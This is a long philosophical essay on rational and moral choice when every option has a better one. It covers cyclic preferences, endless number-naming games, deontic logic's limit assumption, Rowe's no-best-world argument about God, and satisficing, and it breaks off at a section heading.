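Suppose she is considering flat A. C is better, so she is tempted to replace A with C. But under her plan, she would then replace C with B and take B, which is worse than A, so she takes A. The plan is credible because she prefers B to C and has a similar reason to stop at B. If she replaced B with A, she would go on to C, which is worse than B. Each decision to stop therefore depends on what she would do if she continued.

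To follow the plan, she must remember how she reached the current option, because she takes B after some histories and replaces it after others. Vartiainen proves that a plan that doesn't rely on memory works only if some option beats all the others. The model requires the plan to withstand only finitely many departures, so it doesn't cover a reasoner who departs from the plan forever.

The threat requires a third option that beats the tempting one and loses to the one on the table. For the numbers 7 and 8, that option would have to be larger than 8 and smaller than 7, which is impossible. No other plan helps either. The reasoner can always take the number on the table, so a plan that she has no reason to depart from must always lead to at least that number. If the plan had her take 7, she could put 8 on the table instead and end up with 8 or more. The same holds for every number, so the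 plan can never have her take one. But then she deliberates forever and gets the worst outcome, so she has reason to depart from this plan too, by taking whatever number is on the table.

### Drawing lots

The tenant could also leave the choice to chance. One way to compare two lotteries is to draw a flat from each and say that one lottery beats the other if it is more likely to give the better flat than the worse one. Suppose she gives each flat a probability of one third. Against a lottery that always picks C, she wins if she draws B, loses if she draws A and ties if she draws C. Wins and losses also balance against A and B, and therefore against any mixture of the three. If she gave A a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, a lottery that always picked C would beat hers, winning half the time and losing only a quarter of the time.

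A lottery that no other lottery beats in this way is a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in depth in 1984, as *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) recounts. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that every finite menu has a maximal lottery, using von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one option beats all the others, the only maximal lottery picks it with certainty, as *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation* (2023) notes. On the menu that includes flat D, the maximal lottery still gives A, B and C one third each and never draws D.

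The lottery gives the tenant a procedure that no other procedure beats, but it helps her only until she draws. If she draws A, she has a flat that C beats, and if she is then allowed to switch, she has the same reason to switch as before.

No similar lottery exists for the numbers. A fair draw is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1, and equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers would add up to either zero or infinity. An uneven lottery is possible, but it can always be beaten. Since its probabilities add up to 1, there is some N for which the result falls between 1 and N at least 99 per cent of the time, and naming N + 1 beats the lottery at least that often.

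Duggan describes the comparison as a game. Two players each choose an option, and a player scores 1 if her option beats the other's, -1 if it is beaten, and 0 if they tie. When the menu is finite, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of possibly random strategies where neither player can gain by changing only her own. There is no equilibrium when each player tries to name the larger number. Against any strategy, a player can win with a probability as close to 1 as she likes by naming a large enough number. At an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win almost every time, which is impossible.

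This way of comparing lotteries counts wins and ignores their size, which matters in the number-naming game. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and names 2ᵏ if the first head comes on toss k. She names 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each possibility adds 2ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ = 1 to her expected utility, so the total is infinite. If she goes by expected utility, this lottery is better than naming any particular number. But it gives her more than a million only about once in 524,000 tries, so naming a million would nearly always beat it in a direct comparison.

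She can improve even on the lottery by doubling whatever number the coin gives her. She then names 4 instead of 2, 8 instead of 4, and so on, and does better however the coin lands. Both lotteries have infinite expected utility, so expected utility alone doesn't rank the second above the first. She can keep doubling, and each new lottery is better than the last.

If the utilities have a ceiling, she can improve on any lottery by naming a particular number instead of switching to another lottery. For example, when naming n is worth n/(n + 1), every lottery has an expected utility below 1, so naming some number is worth more than the lottery.

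## Is any option permissible when each has a better one?

The rules that select a flat don't select any number, so perhaps it is wrong to name any number. Many people accept that an option is impermissible if a better one is available. It would be wrong, for example, to rescue only one of two swimmers when rescuing both is no harder. This principle rules out every flat, every number, and even refusing to play, since naming 1 is better than naming nothing.

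If an option is forbidden whenever a better one is available, then everything the agent can do is forbidden, yet she has to do something. This seems to conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. In *Infinity in ethics*, Vallentyne and Rubio (2019) find the same pattern in many infinite cases, where plausible rules such as maximising conflict with other plausible principles.

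The conflict is less direct than it looks, because the agent can obey each prohibition taken singly. She can avoid naming 7 by naming 8, and she can avoid naming 8 by naming 9. She has an impossible duty only if her separate duties add up to a duty to obey them all. If duties add up two at a time, anyone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. The tenant would then have an impossible duty. She ought to avoid A and she ought to avoid B, so she ought to avoid both. She also ought to avoid C, so she ought to avoid all three, which are her only options. With the numbers, adding duties two at a time never produces an impossible duty, because any finite set of prohibitions leaves some number she can name. Producing one would require adding up infinitely many duties at once. Someone who rejects that step can hold both that naming any number is wrong and that "ought" implies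 "can", although the agent will still do something wrong whatever she does.

### A tie-breaker that rules out every wine

Unsettled comparisons can also leave an agent with no permissible option, as Herlitz (2020) argues in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice*. Herlitz's chapter *Nondeterminacy and Reasonable Choice* shows how this happens with three wines.

A drinker cares first about how much she will enjoy a wine. She would enjoy a Chablis slightly more than a Pinot Grigio, but she can't rank either of them against a Bordeaux. The Chablis and the Bordeaux are therefore both maximal options. She then decides that when enjoyment leaves two wines unranked, the one with the greener production is better. The Pinot Grigio is the greenest, followed by the Bordeaux and then the Chablis. The Bordeaux now beats the Chablis and the Pinot Grigio beats the Bordeaux, while the Chablis still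 beats the Pinot Grigio because it is more enjoyable. She wanted a way to choose between two permissible wines, but now no wine is permissible because each is worse than another.

The uncovered set and the Schwartz set both contain all three wines. Herlitz doubts this answer, since the drinker cares mainly about enjoyment and the Pinot Grigio is definitely less enjoyable than the Chablis. She could instead eliminate the Pinot Grigio on enjoyment, compare only the other two on greenness, and choose the Bordeaux. But if the shop runs out of Chablis, which she wasn't going to buy, nothing eliminates the Pinot Grigio, and she switches to it because it is greener than the Bordeaux. This switch violates what many choice theorists consider a basic requirement of rationality, that a permissible option stays permissible when other options are removed from the menu.

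Both problems disappear if the tie-breaker settles the comparison that enjoyment left open. If she decides that light, refreshing wines are better than rich ones, both whites beat the Bordeaux and the Chablis is best. But she may then no longer use greenness to break ties, though it seems a good reason for buying one wine and not another. Neither kind of tie-breaker helps in the number-naming game, where the agent can already rank every pair.

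### The limit assumption

Logicians ran into the problem of having no best option when they tried to define "ought". In deontic logic, the study of reasoning about duties and permissions, a common rule is that something is obligatory if the agent does it in all the best options. (Logicians usually state the rule for possible worlds, complete ways things could go, but options are enough for a single choice.) The rule relies on the limit assumption that every non-empty set of options has a best member. The philosopher David Lewis formulated this assumption in 1973 but declined to adopt it (Kaufmann 2017, *The Limit Assumption*).

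Barley's dial, with disaster at 0 and 1 and ever better settings between them, violates the assumption because its set of best settings is empty. Any claim about all the members of an empty set is trivially true, just as it is true of someone with no children that all her children are doctors. Parent points out in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* that everything then becomes obligatory. The agent ought to set the dial to 0 and also ought not to. Since an act is permissible only if avoiding it isn't obligatory, nothing is permissible.

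We could amend the rule so that nothing is obligatory unless at least one option is best. Everything on the dial would then be permissible, including the two disasters. Lewis faced a similar choice of convention in a 1974 essay, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000), when he asked what ought to be the case given that 0 = 1. He treated the choice as arbitrary. It isn't arbitrary on the dial, but neither convention separates the disasters from the other settings. Christoph Fehige, whom Muñoz quotes, concluded in 1994 that no account of cases without a best option is flawless.

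The rule that an agent ought to do whatever she does in all the maximal options can give the wrong result even when a maximal option exists. Suppose she can either visit a dying friend or play the number-naming game, and she can't compare the visit with naming any number. The visit is the only maximal option, since naming any number is worse than naming a larger one. The rule therefore requires her to visit her friend, although the visit isn't better than naming any of the numbers. Linguists who use the limit assumption to explain words like "must" often require only that some option be maximal, and Kaufmann shows that this is too weak. The rule is reliable only if every option that isn't maximal is worse than one that is.

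The linguist Angelika Kratzer's rule for "must" avoids the problem. Under her rule, something is necessary if, from any starting option, the agent can reach one where it is true and stays true through every further move to an equally good or better option. The visit isn't necessary, because an agent who starts from 7 can only move to other numbers. But she must either visit her friend or name a number above 100, and the same is true with any other number in place of 100.

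### Duties that nobody can meet together

Lewis's own rule also works when there is no best option. In *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, Cresswell states a version for a single agent. The agent should do something if one of the ways she could do it is better than every way of not doing it.

Naming 8 is better than naming any number up to 7, so under this rule the agent ought to name more than 7. By the same reasoning, for every n, she ought to name more than n. She can fulfil any one of these duties, because the rule makes something obligatory only if she can do it.

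She can also meet any finite number of these duties together. If she ought to name more than 7, more than 50 and more than 1,000, she can name 1,001. The same holds for any duties the rule produces, as long as betterness is transitive and she can compare every pair of options. For each duty, some option meets it and beats every option that doesn't. If we pick one such option for each duty, the best of those we picked meets them all. If it failed to meet one, the option we picked for that duty would beat it, so it wouldn't be the best.

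But the agent can't meet all her duties, since she would have to name a number larger than every number. Lewis makes the same point with an endless sequence of better and better worlds. He shows that an agent can meet all her duties together on every menu if and only if the limit assumption holds.

On the dial, the agent ought to avoid both ends, because 0.5 beats 0 and 1. She also ought to avoid 0.999, because 0.9999 beats it, and a higter setting likewise beats every other setting between the ends. She must therefore set the dial somewhere above 0.9 and below 1, yet no setting in that range is permissible.

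Conditional duties, the main subject of Lewis's essay, do distinguish the disasters from the rest. You ought not to be robbed, but given that you have been, you ought to get help. Similarly, given that the agent will set the dial to either 0 or 0.999, she ought to set it to 0.999.

Lewis assumes that betterness is transitive, but suppose the tenant uses his rule anyway. She ought to avoid each flat, and she can meet any two of these duties but not all three, whereas with the numbers any finite set of duties can be met. She also has a duty to avoid A and a duty to avoid B, but no duty to avoid both, because that would mean taking C, which B beats. This fits Parent's finding that, under Lewis's rule, the axiom for drawing conclusions from several duties at once depends on a ranking that is transitive and complete.

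### A true dilemma or no duty at all

Someone who keeps the original principle can accept that the number-naming game is a true dilemma, in which the agent acts wrongly whatever she does. This is easier to believe in Fehige's version, where infinitely many people are starving and a man saves n of them by saying n. If he says "one billion", others starve whom he could have saved by saying a larger number, and they can complain that he could have done so without giving anything up. It is a separate question whether his choice also shows a flaw in his character.

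On this position, a man who says "one" also acts wrongly, and the position doesn't yet distinguish him from a man who says "one billion". On the dial, it forbids the disasters along with everything else, so it doesn't help an agent who wants to know what she may do. A defender can add that some wrongs are worse than others, and that saying "one" is much worse than saying "one billion". This doesn't help with the flats, because the comparisons between them form a cycle.

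The opposite position is that the duty to do better lapses when there is no best option, so everything is permissible. It is appealing because nobody should have to answer for a shortfall she couldn't avoid. But it permits setting the dial to 0, which the agent could easily have avoided. It also wrongly makes the permissibility of 0 depend on how good 1 is. If we rebuild the dial so that 1 has the best result of all, only 1 is permissible. If we then make 1 disastrous again, there is no best setting, so 0 becomes permissible too, even though nothing about 0 has changed and infinitely many settings are still better.

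Permitting everything is more attractive for the three flats, since several rules for cycles also select all of them. But suppose the tenant can also rent flat E, which has the highest rent, the least space and the longest commute. Every other flat beats E, yet the menu still has no maximal option, so E is permissible too. We could exclude E by permitting only members of the top cycle or the uncovered set. But both sets are empty for the numbers, so we would face a dilemma there again.

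### Drawing a line

Vallentyne (2001) takes a position between these two. On this view, when there are infinitely many options and none is best, morality can require only that we "almost maximize" or, more weakly, that we do enough. The source, *Infinity in ethics*, is the first version of the encyclopedia entry later revised with Rubio.

Suppose that any setting x between 0 and 1 has value x, and that the disasters at each end have a value of minus 1,000. If almost maximising means coming within 0.01 of the ceiling, which is 1, the agent may choose any setting from 0.99 upwards, except 1 itself. Now suppose that setting x has value 1/(1 − x), so that 0.99 is worth 100 and 0.999 is worth 1,000. There is no ceiling, and for every setting there is another that is better by as much as we like. The agent can't almost maximise, but she can still do enough, for example by choosing a setting worth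 at least 100.

Unlike a dilemma, this position permits some options, and unlike a blanket permission, it forbids both disasters. Any threshold above minus 1,000 is enough to exclude the two ends of the dial. But the exact threshold matters to someone who chooses 0.98, which is worth 50. She acts wrongly if the threshold is 100 and permissibly if it is 40, and nothing about the dial favours one figure over the other. The position also gives up the principle that an option is impermissible if a better one is available, so it needs an argument that settling for enough is reasonable even when more is available without any sacrifice.

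*Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* proposes basing deontic logic on the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. Suppose the options are the whole numbers from 1 up, and larger numbers are better. Then either no number is permissible, which makes the choice a dilemma, or there is a smallest permissible number and every larger one is permissible too. If the smallest is 1, every option is permissible. The principle doesn't favour any of these possibilities.

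In a cycle, the same principle means that if one option is permissible, they all are, just as justification spread to every option under Jitendranath's principles. So either all three of the tenant's flats are permissible or none is, and no threshold can separate them. A threshold can still exclude flat E, because E beats nothing. But if B is permissible, it can't exclude flat D, the slightly worse copy of A, because D beats B.

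### Ranking the options without a verdict

Arntzenius and colleagues think we should stop looking for a line between permissible and impermissible options. They imagine that God offers to let you live for any finite time you choose. If a longer life is always better, there is no single answer to how long a life you should choose. When utility has a ceiling, they suggest the vague guideline "pick a large number", since a large enough number brings you very close to the ceiling. When every extra year adds the same amount of utility, they think even this guideline is unavailable unless someone stipulates an arbitrary threshold. That leaves only a ranking, in which asking for two years is better than asking for one, asking for three is better still, and so on.

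Whether a number is large enough depends on the utilities. Asking for 99 years gets you a utility of 0.99 if n years are worth n/(n + 1), but only about 0.0001 if they are worth n/(n + 1,000,000). The ceiling is 1 in both cases, but in the second you would have to ask for 99 million years to get 0.99. The useful part of the guideline is to get close to the ceiling, which amounts to Vallentyne's "almost maximize".

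On the dial, the ranking puts 0 and 1 below every other setting but doesn't forbid them. This seems too mild a judgment of someone who deliberately chooses a disaster. Defenders of the ranking can reply that she is open to stronger criticism than anyone who chose a setting in between, and that calling her choice "impermissible" would add little. Lewis's essay gives this reply some support by showing how to recover a ranking from the choices an agent ought to make between pairs of options. Someone who believes in a true dilemma and accepts his conditional duties therefore agrees with the ranking's defenders about every comparison, and disagrees only about whether to add that naming a billion is wrong.

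A ranking is less useful to an agent who hasn't chosen yet. It ranks 0.5 above 0, but it also ranks 0.75 above 0.5, and it never gives her a reason to stop. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that it is puzzling what would cause someone to ask for one lifespan rather than another. They compare the case to Buridan's ass, which in practice would go to one of the bales before it starved. The comparison explains how an agent could settle on a number without having a reason to choose that number in particular. But someone who asks for a thousand years has a reason to prefer a thousand and one, while the ass has no reason to prefer the other bale.

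They propose the ranking for endless improvements, and it doesn't carry over to a cycle. It would still count against flat E, which is worse than all the others. But whichever of A, B and C the tenant takes, a critic can object that another was better.

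## Does choosing less than one could reveal a flaw in the chooser?

Even if naming a billion isn't wrong, it may still count against the person who does it. She could have named a larger number without losing anything, and perhaps a kinder or more rational person would have. Two debates depend on whether such a choice reveals a flaw in the chooser. One began in 2016 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and is about whether anyone could be perfectly rational. The other, much older debate is about whether a perfect God could create a world if a better one was always possible.

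### Could anyone be perfectly rational?

In the forum argument, a perfectly rational agent is one who gets at least as much utility as any other available choice would have given her. In the number-naming game, a larger number would always have given her more, so nobody who plays it is perfectly rational. The follow-up post, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, concludes only that economists and game theorists, who often assume perfectly rational agents, should first check that such an agent could exist in the situation they are studying.

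A commenter objected that the game is a question designed to have no answer, like asking for the largest integer, and that failing to answer it is no failure of rationality. The author replied that the lack of an answer is what we should expect if the argument is right, because an agent who used a way to win outright would be perfectly rational. Both sides agree that no number maximises utility, but they disagree about whether "perfectly rational" describes what an agent gets or how she chooses. The argument succeeds if the term describes what she gets; otherwise it needs the further premise that anyone who could have got more could also have chosen more rationally.

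The same reasoning would seem to rule out a perfect shot-putter, since a longer throw is always conceivable. We don't usually fault an athlete's technique for that. But the athlete throws as far as she can, whereas the agent in the game could easily have added another digit. The comparison shows that a result can be beatable without any fault in the person who achieved it, but not that this holds when she could have beaten it herself.

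Another possible reply is that when nobody can win, a perfectly rational agent may name any number she likes. The post answers with a version of the game in which the agent first loses a million units of utility. If she then names 1, she is still 999,999 units down and suffers a horrible fate that she could easily have avoided, so it is hard to call her perfectly rational. The author also doubts that we can require a "reasonably large" number, because the phrase has no objective definition. In this version, though, the agent has a non-arbitrary reason to name at least a million, which is to escape the horrible fate. That reason doesn't give her a reason to go higher.

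### Rowe's principle

In *Can God be Free?*, Rowe (2002) takes the same step with moral goodness instead of rationality. His principle is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a morally better being is possible. Rowe uses "God" to mean a being that is necessarily all-powerful, all-knowing, and so good that no morally better being is possible.

Suppose that for every world God could create, there is a better one he could create. Whichever world he created, the principle implies that a morally better being would be possible, so he wouldn't be God. Creating nothing wouldn't avoid this problem, since creating a good world is better than creating none. Rowe concludes that if there is no best world, there is no God. One objection is that the principle leads to a contradiction, because it implies that God must create a world and also that he must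 not. Rowe replies that the contradiction arises only if God exists, so it counts against God's existence and not against the principle.

The philosophers Norman Kretzmann and Thomas Morris give a reply much like the forum's "question without an answer". If there is no best world, they argue, God's failure to create it is no defect, because nobody can do what is logically impossible. Rowe agrees, but his charge is that God failed to create a better world than the one he did create, which was possible. Rowe imagines a creator who surveys an endless series of ever better worlds and deliberately picks the first, which contains a single moment of pleasure in the life of some lower animal. The lack of a best world would be a poor excuse for that choice.

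Rowe is surely right about this creator, but the example shows only that some choices from an endless series reveal a flaw. A creator who picked the trillionth world might have nothing to excuse.

Rowe's main support for the principle is that a being who knowingly does something less good than it could isn't the best possible being. *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds* (2006) points out that "do something less good" could mean either producing a worse result or acting less well. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, accordingly divides the argument into two premises. The first is that if the world someone creates could have been better, then, other things being equal, so could the act of creating it. The second is that if the act could have been better, so could the agent.

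### A creator who leaves it to chance

In *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994), Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder argue that a creator can be unsurpassable even if the world it creates is not. They imagine Jove, who is all-powerful and all-knowing and has no best world to create. He first rejects unacceptable worlds, such as those where some people's lives aren't worth living. He then numbers the rest from the least good upwards and builds a device that picks a number at random, in this case 777, and creates the matching world.

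Juno does exactly the same, but her device picks 999. Her world is better than Jove's, yet she isn't better than he is, because they differ only in luck. Similarly, if someone had assassinated Mother Teresa in 1990, she would have cared for fewer people, but she wouldn't have been a worse person.

So a better result needn't come from a better agent. This doesn't make Jove unsurpassable, because another creator might use a better procedure. However Jove's device distributes the chances among the worlds (they can't all be equal), a rival could build a device that adds 1,000 to the number his would have picked. Her world would be better than his whatever the draw, because of her design rather than luck.

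Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder discuss a similar rival, Jac, who throws out the worse acceptable worlds before using the device. They answer that if Jac has enough reason to do this once, he has enough reason to do it again, so he will never create anything. This is a good reason for Jac to stop somewhere, but it leaves open whether he would have done better than Jove by throwing out some worlds and then stopping.

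They also admit that the device is unnecessary. Jove could have created world 777 without it, they say, and this wouldn't have reflected badly on him. Their case therefore depends on whether he may choose arbitrarily among acceptable worlds, and on who decides which worlds are acceptable.

### Does a higher standard make a better chooser?

Rowe answers with the example of Thor, a creator who is like Jove but has a higher standard. Jove will settle for any world that passes his tests. Thor won't settle for worlds 1 to 800 as long as he can create a better one, so he picks at random from the rest and gets world 888. Rowe thinks Thor is morally better than Jove because of his higher standard, not because of the world he happened to get. Juno's world is better than Thor's, but she was as willing as Jove to settle for world 1.

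Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, discuss an earlier version of Thor, who refuses anything below world 888, and ask why he draws the line there. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. If his reason is that 888 is better than 887, he should also refuse 888, since 889 is better still, and he will never create anything. He needs a reason that rules out the worlds below his line but not the rest. "No world may contain pointless suffering" would work, but Jove can adopt that principle too. Unless such principles get stricter without end, Jove can adopt the strictest, and then Thor can't have a higher standard.

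Rowe replies that an endless supply of principles may be odd but isn't impossible. He also thinks Thor doesn't need one, because both creators can refuse any world they judge unacceptable when a better one is available. Thor judges more strictly. If there can be an endless series of better worlds, Rowe sees no reason why there can't be an endless series of better creators.

Yu (2014) points out in *The Creation of a Surpassable World* that Jove must choose his tests before he can use his device. If there is always a stricter test, choosing one is as hard as choosing a world, so Jove has a problem even without Thor. Yu also considers a case in which Jove requires only that a world contain rational beings, and his device produces one whose inhabitants are so miserable that they prefer death. Bad luck would no longer seem an adequate defence, because Jove could easily have ruled out such worlds.

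This suggests that a higher threshold makes a better chooser when there is a reason to set it there. A creator who rules out lives of misery is better than one who doesn't, just as the agent who starts a million down is more rational if she insists on naming at least a million. Thor's threshold of 800 has no such reason. Rowe could say that it shows how much Thor cares about goodness, but if caring more always meant a higher threshold, a creator who cared without limit could never settle on one.

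A larger result therefore need not indicate a better chooser. In Fehige's case of the starving people, someone who says "one" evidently cares very little about the others. Someone who says "two billion" saves a billion more people than someone who says "one billion", but it would be rash to conclude that he is kinder.

Rowe's argument doesn't depend on Jove being flawed, however. It requires only that someone better be possible, because God is by definition unsurpassable. Nobody expects a shot-putter, or an ordinary agent who has to name a number, to be unsurpassable. If Thor is even slightly better than Jove, and another creator is slightly better than Thor, Rowe's conclusion follows, though none of them has done anything wrong.

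### Grace, satisficing and reasons to stop

Robert Adams argued in 1972 that God needn't create the best world even if there is one. As Kraay explains, Adams imagines a world whose creatures wouldn't exist in the best world, have lives worth living, and are at least as happy as they would be in any other world. God wouldn't wrong any of them by creating it. The choice needn't show a defect in God's character either, because it could express grace, a disposition to love people regardless of their merit. Similarly, a man who breeds goldfish when he could have bred dogs isn't necessarily at fault.

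Rowe replies that creating the best world might be morally better than creating a lesser one, even if God has no duty to create it. Adams's conditions also fit some endless series of worlds better than others. If the worlds improve because they contain more and more creatures, each creature may already be as happy as it can be. But if the creatures could always be happier, no world meets the condition that they be at least as happy as they would be in any other.

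Kraay sees both Adams and the inventors of Jove as relying on satisficing, choosing an option because it is good enough. The usual defences of satisficing don't apply to God. People satisfice because they lack the time or knowledge to find the best option, but God lacks neither. Someone may decline a second dessert out of moderation, but it would be strange to praise God's moderation in making a worse world when a better one would have required no sacrifice. Even if God may satisfice, a permissible choice needn't be one that only an unsurpassable being would make.

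Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, answers that these defenders of God don't need satisficing. A satisficer aims only at a good enough result, while someone else may aim at as much good as possible but stop short because of a competing consideration. For Adams's God, that consideration is love for particular creatures. For Jove, it is the lack of a best world, since a creator who insisted on the best would create nothing. Tucker thinks choosing some arbitrarily high value is then perfectly rational, but accepts that this is controversial.

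The distinction helps explain why the man who says "one" seems worse than the man who says "one billion". It is hard to believe that someone who says "one" is trying to save as many people as he can. But the lack of a best option is an equally good reason to stop at 777 or at 888, so we can't use it to judge whether a creator who stops at 888 is better than one who stops at 777.

Van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, denies that choosing less than one could reveals a flaw when every option can be improved on. Suppose the Devil lets Susan, a perfect mother, choose the probability that her son will come to a bad end, as long as it is above zero. Whatever she chooses, she could have chosen a lower probability. Van Inwagen argues that this can't make her a less than perfect mother, because being a perfect mother depends on what she is like and not on which options she faces. He applies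 the same reasoning to God.

Susan's choice has a limit, though, since she can bring the danger as close to zero as she likes. Van Inwagen tries to make the case harder by having the Devil multiply the danger by a huge secret number, then offer to divide it by any number she names. But a probability can't exceed 1, so by naming a billion she can still reduce it to at most one in a billion. Rowe's worlds have no such limit, and a creator who stops anywhere gives up more good than he obtains. The example does show that a faultless chooser can make an improvable choice. But the choice still matters in judging the chooser, because if Susan had settled for a probability of one half, we would doubt that she was a perfect mother.

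### A world that nothing surpasses

All these replies accept that there may always be a better world. In *An Unsurpassable World* (2025), as summarised on PhilArchive, Nevin Climenhaga argues instead that our world could be unsurpassable, or maximal, without being the single best, because other worlds may be equally good or impossible to compare with it. Rowe's principle applies only when a better world was available, so it wouldn't count against the creator of an unsurpassable one.

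Climenhaga's argument relies on infinite value. A commenter on the forum gives an example of how hard infinite worlds are to compare. Suppose infinitely many people live in misery and infinitely many live well, and someone makes a million of the miserable lives good. There are still infinitely many lives of each kind, and we can renumber the people so that the new situation matches the old one exactly. So we can't detect the improvement by counting lives, even though a million people are much better off.

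Climenhaga's *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds* (2018) considers two ways to improve an infinitely valuable world, adding valuable things and making the existing ones more valuable, and argues that neither would make our world better. Rubio's *In Defense of No Best World* (2020) rejects the argument's assumptions about value and presents a theory of infinite value on which there is no best world.

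Rowe thinks that if God exists, no better world than ours is possible, and he expects few people to believe that a world with such terrible evils could not be better. Climenhaga's view makes this easier to believe, because removing an evil from an infinitely valuable world might not make that world better. But then relieving another person's pain may not improve the world either, and the reason to do it would have to be that it is better for the person in pain.

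## Is it rational to settle for an option that is good enough?

Someone who names a billion might defend the choice by saying that a billion is enough. This is called satisficing, and its usual defences may apply to an ordinary agent, though they don't apply to God. Herbert Simon conceived the idea, as Byron recounts in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays about it, and it has since influenced fields from economics to evolutionary biology.

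### Saving the cost of a search

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, explains Simon's kind of satisficing as a stopping rule, a rule for when to end a search. A diner walks along a cafeteria counter hoping for a nutritious and reasonably tasty meal. If she satisfices, she takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. If she optimises, she keeps looking until she has seen everything or run out of time, and then takes the best meal she has seen.

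An optimiser may also stop early, but her reason is that she expects to lose by searching further. Suppose a house-hunter has found a house worth 60 units to her, and another week of looking has a one in five chance of turning up a house worth 70. The expected gain is 2 units, so she should stop if the week of looking would itself leave her 3 units worse off. To work this out, she needs to know her chances of finding a better house, which people often don't. A satisficer who wants a house worth at least 55 can stop without knowing those chances. Schmidtz mentions an acquaintance, Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted and decided to take the first house that had at least 85 per cent of them. The first house he looked at scored 85 per cent, and he bought it.

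People who satisfice in this way can still prefer the best option. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, quotes Simon's view that a firm with several satisfactory options will choose the best of those it knows about. This doesn't help in the number-naming game, where the agent has nothing to search for because she already knows all her options, and none of them is best.

### Knowingly taking less

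Slote makes a stronger claim, that it can be rational to turn down something better even when it is freely available. You had a good lunch and aren't hungry, but you would enjoy one of the free snacks in the fridge beside your desk. You leave them alone because you are fine as you are. You aren't dieting or saving your appetite for dinner. In another example, a man selling his house gets a firm offer that he considers good enough. The buyer believes the seller is out of town and expects to wait a few days for a reply, so the seller could wait for a better offer without risking this one. He accepts at once. Slote calls such people moderate, and distinguishes them from ascetics, who try to keep their enjoyments to a minimum.

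Schmidtz objects with the example of a seller who receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory can't be a reason to take the smaller one. Slote largely accepts this. He sees nothing to stop a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 from taking the $90,000, but he finds it unattractive to hold out and strive for more.

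Tenenbaum makes a similar point in *Acting and satisficing* about two ice creams that cost the same and are equally fattening. It is hard to believe that someone may reasonably choose the worse one simply because it is good enough. But if she has already bought it when a shipment of the better one arrives, she may reasonably not bother to exchange it.

### When a maximiser has nothing to recommend

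In these examples, a critic can point to the option that the satisficer should have taken, but in an endless improving sequence, any option she recommends is also worse than another. She also can't explain the satisficer's choice as a sensible way to save effort, because the rules of the number-naming game compensate the player for time spent.

Slote's fairy-tale example comes close to a choice with no best option. A hero who may wish for anything asks for enough money to live comfortably for the rest of his life. He knows that more money would make him better off, but he keeps to his wish even when asked whether he would like more. We don't usually think he is irrational. If he can have any sum and each extra coin does him some good, no sum is best, so we can't fault him for failing to choose the best one.

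Schmidtz borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so fast that whenever she drinks it, she would have done better to wait another day. Schmidtz thinks she could rationally set a year-end deadline and drink the wine on New Year's Eve. Although she can't justify choosing that day over the next, she can justify picking some day, because otherwise she would never drink the wine.

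Comparing "some day" with "never" explains why she should stop waiting, but not when. If the wine will be barely drinkable tomorrow and superb by New Year's Eve, tomorrow is a poor choice, but the comparison doesn't show why, because tomorrow also counts as "some day". A threshold would show why, because she could insist on waiting until the wine is superb, although she may still put off drinking it on any day after that.

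Tucker discusses a genie who offers to give your life any level of welfare you choose. The philosopher Roy Sorensen thinks any choice is irrational, because no level is best. Several philosophers disagree, including Tucker. He gives the same answer here as in God's case. If you want your life to go as well as possible, choosing a very high level serves that aim far better than sending the genie away.

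### Three thresholds

*Satisficing and substantive values* distinguishes two kinds of threshold for being good enough. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of goodness, while a comparative one requires the outcome to be reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Tucker's examples are 50 units and 90 per cent of the best option. If the best option is worth 100 units, an option worth 92 meets both thresholds and an option worth 50 meets only the first.

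When no option is best, an agent who sets a comparative threshold must measure it from something else. If the utilities have a ceiling, she can use that. Suppose naming the number n is worth 1 − 1/n, so the ceiling is 1 and each number falls short of it by 1/n. An option is ε-optimal if its utility is within ε of the ceiling, where ε is a small amount the agent chooses. Here that means n ≥ 1/ε, so an agent who chooses an ε of 0.01 may name any number from 100 upwards. If she instead requires a share of the ceiling, such as 90 per cent, she may name any number from 10 upwards.

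| Threshold | Naming n is worth 1 − 1/n | Naming n is worth n |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.01 of the ceiling | 100 and above | Undefined |
| At least 90 per cent of the ceiling | 10 and above | Undefined |
| At least 0.9 units | 10 and above | Every number |
| At least 50 units | Nothing | 50 and above |

The first two thresholds fail when naming the number n is worth n, because there is no ceiling. Calling the ceiling infinite doesn't help, since no finite number is within 0.01 of infinity or amounts to 90 per cent of it.

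The share also depends on where the utility scale starts, which is usually arbitrary. If we add 1 to every utility, naming n is worth 2 − 1/n and the ceiling is 2. The agent now needs only 1.8 units, so she may name 5, although the options have not changed. We can avoid this by measuring how much of the distance from the worst option to the ceiling each choice covers. Naming 1 is the worst option, and the agent must name at least 10 to cover 90 per cent of the distance, wherever the scale starts.

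An absolute threshold works when there is no upper limit on how much an option can be worth, as with the dial. If there is a limit, the threshold may be too high for any option to meet. For example, no option meets a threshold of 50 units if every option is worth less than 1.

### Why stop there and not higher?

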